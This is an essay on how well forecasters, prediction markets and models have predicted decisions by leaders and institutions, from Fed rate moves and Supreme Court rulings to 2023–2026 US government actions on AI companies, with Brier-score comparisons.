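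The outcome that markets favoured shortly before each meeting happened every time, so Warsh hasn't yet produced a real surprise. But about a month ahead, prices for the September and October meetings had an average score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Although two meetings are far too few to establish an error rate, they are a reason to doubt that markets predict the Fed perfectly.

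The July decision came closest to being a surprise. The day before, traders put the chance of a rate rise at 30%, which Morningstar's *Fed Holds Steady in July, Giving Few Hints On What’s to Come* calls unusual by recent standards. CME Group blamed the uncertainty on Warsh's dislike of guidance. Economists seemed more confident, since all 104 in a Reuters poll expected no change, according to Newsquawk's *PREVIEW* (2026). But like the scholars asked about Ukraine, they predicted an outcome without giving its probability. The asset manager PIMCO (2026) expects the lack of guidance to bring larger surprises eventually, in either direction.

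October's meeting shows that traders could still get guidance from Warsh's colleagues. Inflation rose to 3.7% in September, and several reports came in hotter than expected, which would normally have made a rate rise more likely. Instead, the odds of a rise fell sharply, and the Fed did not raise rates in October. Howard attributes the fall in the odds to the officials who called publicly for patience, although hiring had also been weak.

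Investors' strong expectation of a rate rise may have made one less likely this time, whereas under earlier chairs it probably made one more likely. When investors expect the Fed to raise rates, they push up government bond yields, which makes borrowing more expensive and can reduce the need for a rise. Howard notes that high bond yields had tightened financial conditions without the Fed acting. Warsh had welcomed a similar move in July, while denying that the Fed had to follow it with a rate rise.

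### Lawyers against a statistical model

The justices of the US Supreme Court give almost no hints about how they will rule, but they have a long record that statisticians have tried to use to predict their decisions. In the best-known test, the law professor Theodore Ruger and three co-authors (2004) compared the forecasts of a simple statistical model with those of legal experts for the cases argued in the term that began in October 2002. The model used only six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The experts could use any information, including the relevant law.

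Over 68 cases, the model correctly predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the experts. They were about equally accurate on the votes of individual justices, at 67% for the model and 68% for the experts. The model predicted more outcomes correctly because it was better on justices near the middle of the Court, such as Sandra Day O'Connor, whose votes decided the close cases.

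Both did less well than it seems, because the Court reverses roughly two-thirds of the cases it hears. Predicting reversal every time would probably have beaten the experts too. The Court chooses its own cases, and justices have little reason to take one they think the lower court got right.

*Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014) applied the statistical approach to far more cases. Its model builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, and combines their results. Using only information available before each decision, it correctly predicted 69.7% of outcomes across 7,700 cases from 1953 to 2013. A later version, described in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), covered nearly two centuries and correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of justices'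 votes.

Over the past century, the later model beat a simple baseline rule by only about 5%. The baseline had an advantage, because the researchers tuned it on the same cases they used to test it. Even so, the practical gain is small. A forecaster who always gives a 67% chance of reversal earns a Brier score of 0.22 if 67% of cases are reversed. One who predicts each outcome with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time earns 0.21.

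The two accuracy figures also show that having nine voters does little to help a forecaster. Suppose a model predicts each justice's vote correctly 72% of the time and its errors are independent. In a unanimous case, it would identify the winning side about 92% of the time, because the errors would mostly cancel out. The real model did slightly worse on outcomes than on votes. Close cases explain some of this, but the model probably also tends to get most of the justices' votes wrong in the same cases.

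These results are now old. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman later studied the players of Blackman's game, whose combined predictions got about 80% of outcomes right between 2011 and 2017. That is well above the reversal rule's accuracy, but it is the best result from a huge number of ways to combine the players' predictions, so luck probably helped. Newer work with AI doesn't settle whether machines now predict better than the players. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 32 language models how they would have voted in 1,749 cases decided between 2006 and 2026. Their answers measure their politics rather than their ability to forecast, and a model may already have read about the ruling.

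### The ruling on Trump's tariffs

A famous case can attract far more attention and betting than the average one. On 5 November 2025 the US Supreme Court heard arguments about whether an emergency-powers law allowed Trump to impose many of his tariffs. Prediction markets had given him between a 40% and a 50% chance of winning, which fell to about 30% after several conservative justices asked sceptical questions. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled against him 6–3.

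A forecast of 30% scores 0.09, and it was made three and a half months before the ruling. The justices seem to have unintentionally signaled the outcome at oral argument, although justices sometimes argue against the side they end up supporting. The reversal rule would have failed here because the federal appeals court had also ruled against the tariffs, so a reversal would have been a win for Trump.

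Traders also had to guess when the ruling would come. The Court usually finishes its cases by early summer but doesn't say in advance which day it will decide each one. A contract on whether it would strike down the tariffs by the end of January would have settled at "no", however well its buyers understood the justices.

### Which features help?

The two bodies share several features that Trump's choice of a Fed chair lacked.

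| Feature | Federal Reserve | Supreme Court | If one member changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated decisions | Eight a year | Dozens a year | The record remains but is less relevant |
| Few options | Usually no change or a quarter point | Affirm or reverse | Stays |
| Known date | Yes | Only roughly | Stays, unless a chair alters the calendar |
| Published reasons | Statements and an inflation target | Written opinions | Stays, but the newcomer has fewer |
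| Several voters | 12 | Nine | Stays, and matters most when votes are lopsided |
| Deliberate signals | Speeches and projections | Almost none | Depends on the person |

Deliberate signalling looks like the most valuable of these in the last few days before a decision. The Court has most of the others, and a model that used them got about 70% of outcomes right, hardly better than the reversal rule. The Fed has all of them, including signalling, and traders got every outcome right the day before. The comparison is imperfect because the Fed also reacts to public economic figures, and the Court has no equivalent. Signals also need to be reliable, and Trump's remarks about his candidates for Fed chair were not.

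Repeated decisions also give forecasters a base rate and let them learn which signals to trust. Both benefits shrink when the people change. Ruger's model was trained on 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices, who had sat together since 1994. That was an unusually long time without a new justice, and the model would have needed rebuilding once one arrived. Katz and colleagues designed their model to keep working as justices came and went, which probably makes it more useful despite its lower hit rate.

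How much one newcomer matters depends on the margin. A new justice can reverse the result of a case that would have gone 5–4, but not one that would have gone 9–0. At the Fed, Rosenberg and Rainey report that the committee voted 9–3 in July to leave rates alone, with all three dissenters wanting a rise, so four more members would have had to switch sides for a rise to pass. The vote for September's increase was 12–0 (Rogers, 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*), so no single member's vote decided that one either.

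A chair can do more than cast one vote, by persuading colleagues and changing how the committee works. Warsh has already reduced the signals available to forecasters, and he will soon reduce the number of rate decisions. Howard reports that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will deal only with strategy, and that by 2028 only six meetings a year will set rates. But the other voters limit what a forecaster can infer from the chair alone. Trump had wanted lower rates, and someone who expected his nominee to deliver them would have been wrong by September, when the headline of Mueller (2026) was *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*. By the morning of the decision, markets overwhelmingly expected the increase, according to *Federal Open Market Committee press conference* (Volkova, 2026).

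## Does it help to model the leader's interests or character?

Trump wanted lower interest rates, but Warsh, the Fed chair he chose, raised them. Inflation may have left any chair little choice, or Trump may have misjudged Warsh. Forecasters should study the inflation figures or Warsh himself, depending on whether they believe circumstances or character drives his decisions.

### How much difference does one leader make?

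Tolstoy thought that famous leaders were labels for events that no individual controlled. Marx allowed leaders some choice, but only among options inherited from the past. The military historian John Keegan thought that the political story of the twentieth century could be told through the lives of six men, including Lenin, Hitler and Churchill. The sociologist Max Weber took a middle position, that individuals matter a great deal where bureaucracy and custom don't constrain them.

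These views imply different patterns of forecasting error. If decisions depend on circumstances, someone who knows the state of the economy and the army should forecast as well as the leader's biographer, and a change of leader shouldn't make forecasts worse. If decisions depend on the leader, errors should rise when a new leader takes over and shrink as forecasters learn that leader's habits. If Weber was right, the rise should be large in a dictatorship and small in a country with strong courts and parties.

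Recessions and crises often bring leaders down, so comparing a country before and after a change of leader doesn't settle whether the leader made a difference. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of those deaths has nothing to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which may be a response to trouble in the country. They found 77 natural or accidental deaths between 1945 and 2000, of which 57 had usable data on economic growth. For each of these, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after.

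On average, economic growth hardly changed after a leader died, presumably because good leaders died as well as bad ones. But growth in individual countries rose or fell by more than was usual for them. In China, for instance, annual growth averaged 1.7% under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

| Leaders who died | Deaths | Extra variation in growth, compared with normal | Effect of a better leader on annual growth |
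|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 31% | 1.5 percentage points |
| Autocrats | 29 | 62% | 2.1 percentage points |
| Democrats | 22 | 0% | None detected |

(A "better leader" here is one standard deviation above average, which means better than about five leaders in six. Six of the deaths don't appear in either group.)

The result for all leaders would arise by luck about 2% or 6% of the time, depending on the statistical test. The contrast between autocrats and democrats fits Weber's view, but it is weaker than it looks, because the gap between 62% and zero is only about one and a half standard errors by a rough calculation. The effect was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties, but there were only nine of them.

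Even if leaders matter this much, knowing their quality would improve a growth forecast only modestly. Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year for other reasons. If those variations are independent from one year to the next, knowing every leader's quality perfectly would cut the squared error of a one-year forecast by about 6%, and that of a forecast of five-year average growth by about 23%.

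Nobody knows leaders' quality perfectly. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Jones and Olken found that when a leader died, neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. So a forecaster may be right to expect a dictator's death to change growth without knowing in which direction.

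Growth is a demanding test of whether leaders matter, because a president has less direct control over the economy than over an air strike. Inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in armed conflict, but wars are rare enough that the study could easily have missed an effect. Their study is decent evidence that some leaders matter, but it offers very little guidance on how much a forecast of one decision should depend on who makes it.

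### What does a bargaining model do?

Most leaders have to deal with ministers, generals, legislators or allies before they get what they want. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has built models that forecast the result of such bargaining. He describes an older and a newer version in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011). In outline, they work like this:

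1. List everyone who can influence the decision.
2. Place each player's position on a scale, usually from 0 to 100.
3. Rate each player's influence, and how much each one cares about the issue.
4. For every pair of players, work out whether either would gain by challenging the other.
5. Move the players who would give way, and repeat.

Experts on the country or company usually supply the ratings. The simplest version skips the challenges and takes an average of the positions, weighted by influence and interest:

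forecast = Σ(influence × interest × position) / Σ(influence × interest)

Suppose three people are arguing over the level of a new tariff.

| Player | Preferred tariff | Influence | Interest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Finance minister | 10% | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Party leader | 20% | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |

The forecast is a tariff of (50 × 50 + 40 × 10 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 31%. If the president's interest doubles to 1, the forecast rises to 37%.

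The full model adds the threats. In the older version, a player resists a challenge with a probability equal to that player's interest in the issue, and otherwise gives in. Suppose the finance minister would resist the president 80% of the time, the president would win 70% of the resulting fights, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Challenging the minister is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.76. If leaving the minister alone is worth 0.5, the president makes the challenge. If the president would win only 30% of the fights, a challenge is worth 0.44 and the president holds back.

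The newer version adds a rating for resolve, which is how strongly a player prefers losing to compromising. Players start unsure whether their rivals prefer coercion to compromise and whether those rivals would fight back, and they revise their beliefs as the rounds go on. The bargaining stops when another round would leave the players worse off on average.

If the president can set the tariff alone, the right forecast is 50%, and 31% is badly wrong. Bueno de Mesquita accepts this limit, saying in Publishers Weekly's *Politics Is Predictable* (2009) that the model doesn't apply where individuals make choices without needing to negotiate. A forecaster could give the president all the influence, but the model would then return the president's own position, which someone had already had to estimate.

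The model's output is also a point on a scale, but most prediction-market questions have yes-or-no answers. A forecast of a 31% tariff doesn't give the probability that the tariff will exceed 25%. To estimate that probability, the forecaster can run the model many times with slightly different ratings and count how often the result is above 25%.

### Was it right 90% of the time?

The best-known claim for the older model is that it was right in about 90% of more than 1,700 cases. That number comes from Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst in American intelligence and published an assessment in 1995. The figure is hard to interpret, and Bueno de Mesquita himself says that most such assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

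Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in 2002 that the government experts who supplied the ratings were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out Feder's stricter measure, which Feder called the bull's eye. The model hit it about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts. When the model and the experts disagreed, the model was right.

That is a real advantage if the scoring was fair, but Tetlock wanted more evidence. In *Reading tarot on K Street* (2009), his review of Bueno de Mesquita's *The Predictioneer's Game*, he called for independent scoring of forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita quotes the review's objections at length and answers them in *Judging Judgment* (2010).

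One objection is that a 90% hit rate means little if the questions were easy, such as whether it will stay dry in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita responds with a list of 18 questions to which analysts had applied his model, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed, and what policy Egypt would adopt towards Israel. These aren't obviously easy, but the CIA hasn't released the dates when its analysts asked them. The dates matter because the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, collapsed on its third day, and its failure was much harder to predict on the first morning than on the third.

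Bueno de Mesquita also points to hundreds of forecasts that journals accepted or published before the outcomes were known. These are better evidence than the classified ones because anyone can check them. He reports that his 2009 book correctly predicted, against the mainstream view, that the Copenhagen climate summit that year would fail, though he scored that forecast himself.

Tetlock's more serious objection is that individual experts are easy to beat. Averaging several people's forecasts is usually enough to outperform them, so the model may be an elaborate way of taking an average. A good test would compare the model with the average of the same experts' own predictions. Feder's reported figures don't include that comparison.

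Bueno de Mesquita tested the newer model against a forecast of no change. Using data from 1980, the model predicted how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. The no-change forecast was more accurate during the 1980s, but the model was generally more accurate after 1990. He describes the early errors as the model predicting changes too soon, but those forecasts would still have misled anyone who relied on them at the time. Although the inputs dated from 1980, he designed this version long after the Cold War ended, when he already knew that many countries had become more democratic.

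### A simple average against the experts' models

*The European Union Decides* (2006), by Robert Thomson and his co-authors, describes a fairer contest. The researchers interviewed people close to EU negotiations about 162 disputed issues, such as the wording of health warnings on tobacco, and recorded what each government wanted on a scale from 0 to 100. Several teams then used the same data to predict the outcomes.

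The weighted average, which the book calls the compromise model, made the best predictions. Bueno de Mesquita's older model did much worse, according to Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) in *Evidence with insight*, the book's closing chapter. The older model had matched or slightly beaten its rivals in a smaller test in 1994, but Schneider and colleagues attribute that result to luck.

Bueno de Mesquita later ran his newer model on the same issues, and on nine more for which experts had also rated each player's resolve. The table shows each method's average error, in points on the 100-point scale, when all the players have equal influence.

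| Method | All 162 issues | 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on | Nine issues with resolve ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older bargaining model | 30.2 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| Newer bargaining model | 22.8 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| Weighted average | 22.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 |

If outcomes were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would miss by 25 points. So even the best of these methods wasn't very accurate across all 162 issues. (Always answering 50 would do worse than that if many outcomes fell at the ends of the scale.)

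The newer model did best where Bueno de Mesquita expected it to, on issues where the players couldn't fall back on an agreed policy and had to fight over the outcome. Its score on the nine issues looks excellent, with an average miss of 8.9 points. That rose to 22.2 points when he replaced the resolve ratings with a uniform 50, which suggests that knowing who will refuse to compromise improves forecasts more than sophisticated mathematics does. But with nine issues, one or two bad misses could account for most of the rise. He also knew the outcomes when he ran these tests, and for some of them he chose the version that correlated better with the outcomes.

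Schneider and colleagues think compromise works so well in the EU because governments expect to need each other's help on later issues, so they avoid outvoting or threatening one another. The same might be true of a cabinet or a company's board, but is much less likely to be true of a president and a foreign enemy. The data also leave out proposals that the European Commission withdrew or that nobody had settled in time. Including talks that collapsed would probably have made the compromise model look worse.

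The average may also have won partly because the data were rough. In *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, Slapin invented 150 issues and settled each by a rule in which one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He then added random errors to the recorded positions and tested whether a researcher could still identify the rule. When the errors were typically 4 points, the true rule beat a compromise rule in 77% of the simulations. When they were typically 8 points, it won less than 2% of the time. Errors in several positions tend to cancel out in an average, but a rule that depends on one player's exact position is affected by any error in that position.

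*Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error* (2013) reaches the opposite conclusion. It used simulated data that more closely resembled real preferences, and found that if decisions had really followed a model based on formal procedures, that model would still have predicted them best. This disagreement matters a lot to people who want to explain how the EU works, but less to forecasters. Anyone estimating what a general or a chief executive wants will make errors of at least 8 points in 100. A crude average that stays accurate despite those errors may be the better forecasting tool, even if it misdescribes how the decision is made.

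### Can speeches reveal a leader's character?

Bargaining models take the leader's wishes as an input. The experts who misjudged Putin in 2022 got that input wrong, so a better model of bargaining wouldn't have corrected their forecasts. Some political psychologists try to infer leaders' character from their public statements.

One method, operational code analysis, measures a leader's beliefs about conflict and cooperation. Software searches a speech for verbs that describe political actions. It sorts them by whether the speaker's side or someone else is acting, and rates each one on a scale from punishing and threatening to promising and rewarding. If a leader describes 40 actions by his own side, 28 cooperative and 12 hostile, his strategy score is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40. The same calculation for other people's actions shows how friendly or hostile he thinks the world is.

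Leadership trait analysis, which the political scientist Margaret Hermann developed, uses word counts to score leaders on seven traits, including distrust of others, need for power and belief in their own ability to control events. Frequent use of words like "perhaps" raises a leader's score for complex thinking, while frequent use of words like "certainly" lowers it. Hermann favours interviews over prepared speeches, because a speech may reveal more about the speechwriter than about the leader.

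Researchers have mostly used these scores to explain decisions that leaders had already made. For example, Stephen Dyson's 2006 profile of Tony Blair found that Blair believed strongly in his ability to control events and scored low on complex thinking, which fits his decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But someone who already knows the outcome can usually find a trait that fits it, and the profile doesn't show how many leaders with similar scores stayed out of wars.

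To turn a leader's profile into a probability, a forecaster needs to compare how common that profile is among leaders who act and among those who don't. Suppose leaders attack in 5% of comparable crises, and a certain profile is twice as common among those who attack as among those who don't. A leader with that profile then has about a 9.5% chance of attacking. That is a useful but small change for a lot of work, and the "twice as common" figure is invented. Estimating the real figure would take many profiles, recorded before the decisions and scored afterwards.

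Character is also a poor guide to timing because it changes slowly. Trump was presumably much the same man in June 2025, when he bombed Iran, as in May 2026, when he called off an attack. A sudden change in how a leader talks might be more informative, but leaders who plan a surprise choose their words to hide it. A forecaster who assumed public remarks were sincere would have believed Trump's promise of a two-week wait.

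Profiles are probably most useful when a leader is new to the job and forecasters have few past decisions to count. Once a governor has acted on thousands of bills, that record is likely to be a better guide than a profile based on the governor's word choice.

### Asking a language model to play the leader

An older way to forecast a decision is to have people act it out, with one person playing the leader and others playing the rivals. Schneider and colleagues note that such role playing may produce more accurate forecasts than sophisticated theoretical models. Language models make role playing easier. A forecaster can give a model an AI-written biography and the day's intelligence, tell it to answer as Putin or Trump, and repeat the exercise a thousand times with different briefings.

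The results shouldn't be read as probabilities, because every run shares any errors the language model makes about Putin. If the simulated Putin invades in 700 runs out of 1,000, the real chance of war could still be higher or lower than 70%.

Past decisions are also a bad test, because the language model's training data probably covers them. A model that "predicts" the 2022 invasion of Ukraine may just be repeating what was in that data, and telling it to ignore the outcome is unlikely to work reliably. A fair test would use decisions made after the training data ended, with the forecasts recorded beforehand. It would also ask the same model for an ordinary forecast, without having it play the leader, since AI systems already do well at those. Published tests that meet these conditions are hard to find, so there is little reason yet to trust a forecast from a model playing a president over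 one from a model asked directly what the president will do.

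## How well have decisions about AI been forecast so far?

Modelling a leader helps only if someone thinks to ask what that leader will do. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) called the firing a stunning shake-up.

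No public forecast seems to have anticipated the dismissal, though one market had the chance. Traders on Manifold had been betting on Altman's job, mostly with play money, since September. The price held steady until the day he was fired and then collapsed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). (The copy of the chart in that newsletter shows a gradual decline from October, as if traders had sensed trouble, but the newsletter blames a display bug.)

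The traders weren't necessarily careless, since the chief executive of a successful company is unlikely to lose the job in any given week, and the directors who removed Altman kept the plan secret even from him.

### From 10% to 55% in a day

Over the weekend, Polymarket users began betting on whether Altman would be chief executive again by the end of the year. They apparently expected him to return until Sunday, when Bloomberg reported that the board had appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The price of a bet on Altman's return then fell to 10 cents, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). The Monday prices below come from CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). Altman returned, so higher prices earn better Brier scores.

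| Time in the US | Chance of a return | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| After Shear's appointment | 10% | 0.81 |
| Monday, around midday | 18% | 0.67 |
| Monday afternoon | 48% to 53% | 0.27 to 0.22 |
| Late on Monday night | 55% | 0.20 |

The 10% price was consistent with the news at the time. Altman had spent the weekend negotiating with the board without success. Early on Monday Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors, said it had hired him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former chairman. Fortune (2023) wrote that the saga "seemed to wrap".

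Then most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and join Altman unless the directors resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft's job offer, which had seemed to settle the matter, gave the staff somewhere to go. Microsoft and other investors were also pushing for Altman's return. The board split when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had reportedly played a key part in removing Altman, said he regretted it and signed the staff's letter.

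The rise from 10% to 55% means traders treated Monday's news as 11 times likelier if Altman was coming back than if he wasn't. On Sunday, someone using Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model could in principle have foreseen the reversal, but only by listing the staff as a player and rating their influence above the board's, which few people would have done before the letter appeared.

On Wednesday morning OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board, sooner than traders had expected. Late on Monday they still gave Shear a 68% chance of being chief executive at the end of the week, so many of those who expected Altman back must have thought his return would take longer.

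Traders set these prices with very little money. They had bet $210,579 on Altman's return by Monday night and a little over $275,000 by Wednesday, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement*. One person accounted for about $30,000 of that. The trader with the largest remaining bet against his return had lost about $10,000. According to Struct, 225 traders had bet a total of $367,000 by the end, roughly an eight-hundredth of what people bet on the next Fed chair.

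Prediction markets have since opened questions on whether Altman will leave again. Kalshi's description of *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO this year?* begins with the 2023 crisis. According to Orrery's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?*, Polymarket traders in May 2026 gave him a 23% chance of being out before 2027, but they had bet only $11.89 on the question in the previous 24 hours.

### Federal decisions since January 2025

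Forecasts of the US government's decisions about AI have a patchier record. In the table, "none known" means that no public forecast has come to light, though someone may have made one.

| Decision and outcome | Who decided | Date | A month before | A week before | A day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Joe Biden's AI order | Trump | January 2025 | Market open, price unknown | Market open, price unknown | Market open, price unknown |
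| Permission to sell H200 chips to China | Trump | 8 December 2025 | None known | None known | None known |
| Order against state AI laws | Trump | 11 December 2025 | "Yes", with no probability | None known | None known |
| Anthropic named a supply-chain risk | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, with Trump | 27 February 2026 | None known | Market open, price unknown (4 days) | 49%, then 25% |
| No US–China AI safety channel at a summit | Trump and Xi Jinping | By 17 May 2026 | None known | 70% for a channel (5 days) | Unknown |
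| Order on sharing new models with the government | Trump | 2 June 2026 | 38% (24 days) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic forced to withdraw two models | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials | 12 June 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
| One of those models back on public sale | Lutnick's department | 1 July 2026 | Not yet a question | 30% to 65% | About 24% |
| White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments | Trump and company heads | 29 September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

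Among the early forecasts covered here, the one about Trump's order against state AI laws came closest to succeeding. The 2025 State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that he would issue an order banning such laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He signed an order against them within two months. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* explains the reasoning behind the forecast. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a bill, so supporters of a moratorium had to turn to the president.

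That was good reasoning, and it didn't rely on a theory of Trump's character. But a "yes" without a probability can't be given a Brier score, and the forecast was at most half right at the time of the report's review, because the Supreme Court hadn't ruled. The order also directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, rather than banning anything itself.

Traders had plenty of warning of Trump's executive order on state AI laws, but there was apparently no market on whether he would sign it. A draft leaked in November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Preemption Order to Threaten Boldest State Law Efforts* (2025), and Trump announced on 8 December that he would sign an order that week. People on Manifold were already betting on whether Congress would pass a law to override the states, but the market's creator ruled on 19 November that an executive order wouldn't count.

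Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an advanced AI chip, after weeks of discussion with advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The options ranged from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything. A correct forecast of his choice would still have been a poor guide to what happened next, because China resisted the imports. In May, Octagon's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026) still described that resistance as the main obstacle to deliveries.

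### An ultimatum with a deadline

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5:01pm that Friday. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The label normally applies to firms from hostile countries.

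Polymarket had a contract on whether Hegseth would "ban Claude" by the end of March. According to an article on Webull, the price reached 49%, apparently on the night before the deadline, and then fell to 25%, with more than $345,000 traded. Hegseth announced the designation that Friday. If it counted as a ban, the two prices have Brier scores of 0.26 and 0.56, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get, even though the threat specified a date and time.

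Traders may have expected a deal. A ban required Anthropic to refuse the terms and Hegseth to carry out his threat. If traders gave Anthropic an 80% chance of refusing, a price of 25% for a ban implies a 31% chance that Hegseth would then act. Bush and Obama vetoed 71% of the bills that reached them after they had threatened a veto in their own names. Hegseth's 31% looks low for a threat that specific, although a defense secretary threatening a supplier is in a different position from a president threatening Congress.

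The wording of the questions mattered too. The answer to Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* became "yes" only when the legal paperwork existed, so a tweet from Hegseth wasn't enough. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent its formal notice on 5 March. A question with a deadline of 28 February could therefore have had opposite answers on two sites if only one of them counted the tweet.

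Traders were better at predicting how the designation would affect Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that their estimate of the company's chance of reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, so the 83% forecast scores 0.03 if a private funding round counts.

### Small markets in May 2026

In early May, newspapers reported that the White House was considering an order for the government to review AI models before their release. Kalshi's price for such an order by the end of the year jumped from 37% to 66% in a day, then fell to 48% the next. As of 9 May, traders put the chance at 18% by 1 June, 38% by 1 July and 55% by the end of the year, according to Octagon's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026). They had bet only about $10,000 across all three dates,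 and the price for 1 June once rose without any trades.

On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily share their most capable models with the government before release. The 38% forecast scores 0.38 if a voluntary scheme counts as a federal review and 0.14 if it doesn't. The White House had dismissed the newspaper reports as speculation and said its order would build on voluntary sharing, so anyone who believed this statement would have forecast the order's contents well.

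Octagon also publishes its own model's probabilities. They were within two percentage points of the market price for all three dates, so they told readers little beyond what the price already did.

The forecast of a US–China safety channel comes from *Podcast Predictions Retrospective* (2026), an unsigned website that compares podcasters' claims with Kalshi's prices. It shows the contract at 70% on 12 May and later settling at "no", which gives a score of 0.49. The 70% may be unreliable, because some of the other price changes on the site contradict the outcomes listed beside them.

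### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told US officials that his researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a more tightly restricted version. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company took both models offline for everyone.

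A market on this model could have run for only three days before the order. Somebody could have asked months earlier whether the government would force any AI company to withdraw a model, but no forecast on that question is known.

People began forecasting Fable 5's return date almost at once. Polymarket's question, which Struct carries, apparently dates from the day after the order. The table gives Polymarket's price for a return to US customers by the end of 1 July, except in the last row, where the deadline is 3 July.

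| Date | Chance of a return | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 78.5% | 0.05 |
| 18 June | 73% | 0.07 |
| 23 June | 34% | 0.44 |
| 24 June, evening | 65% | 0.12 |
| 25 June, after a spike | 30% | 0.49 |
| 30 June | About 24% | 0.58 |

The 15 June price comes from CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), and the 24 June price from Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*. The last price is from Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*, for a contract that had apparently just opened, so it may reflect very few trades. The other three are from FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026).

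Forecasts usually improve as the event approaches, but these mostly got worse. Some decline was reasonable because less time remained before the deadline. If the daily chance had stayed the same, a price of 78.5% on 15 June would have fallen to about 54% by the 23rd. It fell to 34%, so traders had cut their estimate of the daily chance from about 9% to 5%, even though Trump had said in an interview on 19 June that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

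A question's wording can also change a forecast's score. Two weeks ahead, Kalshi reported a 57% chance that Fable 5 would return "before July 1". It returned on July 1, so the literal answer was no, and the forecast scores 0.32. If the question had said "by July 1", the same forecast would have scored 0.18.

FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, published the most detailed forecast. It used its AI forecaster to estimate what would happen under four explanations of the order, then combined the results. On 23 June the combined forecast gave a 29% chance of a return by 1 July and a median date of 9 July. FutureSearch later said that its timing was close and that three of its four main predictions were right.

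That grade is generous. The 29% scores 0.50, though missing by eight days sounds close. The forecast also gave foreign customers only about a 5% chance of access by 1 July, and they got it on the same day as Americans, which scores 0.90. FutureSearch counts the outcome as the "compromise" it thought most likely, but it had described that compromise as one in which foreign access stayed limited.

A simpler forecast did better. When asked directly for a date on 20 June, the company's AI forecaster gave a median of 2 July (FutureSearch, 2026). The author saw that answer but preferred the more elaborate forecast. One case doesn't show that simple forecasts are better, but a long analysis can make a forecast worse.

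### The questions nobody asked

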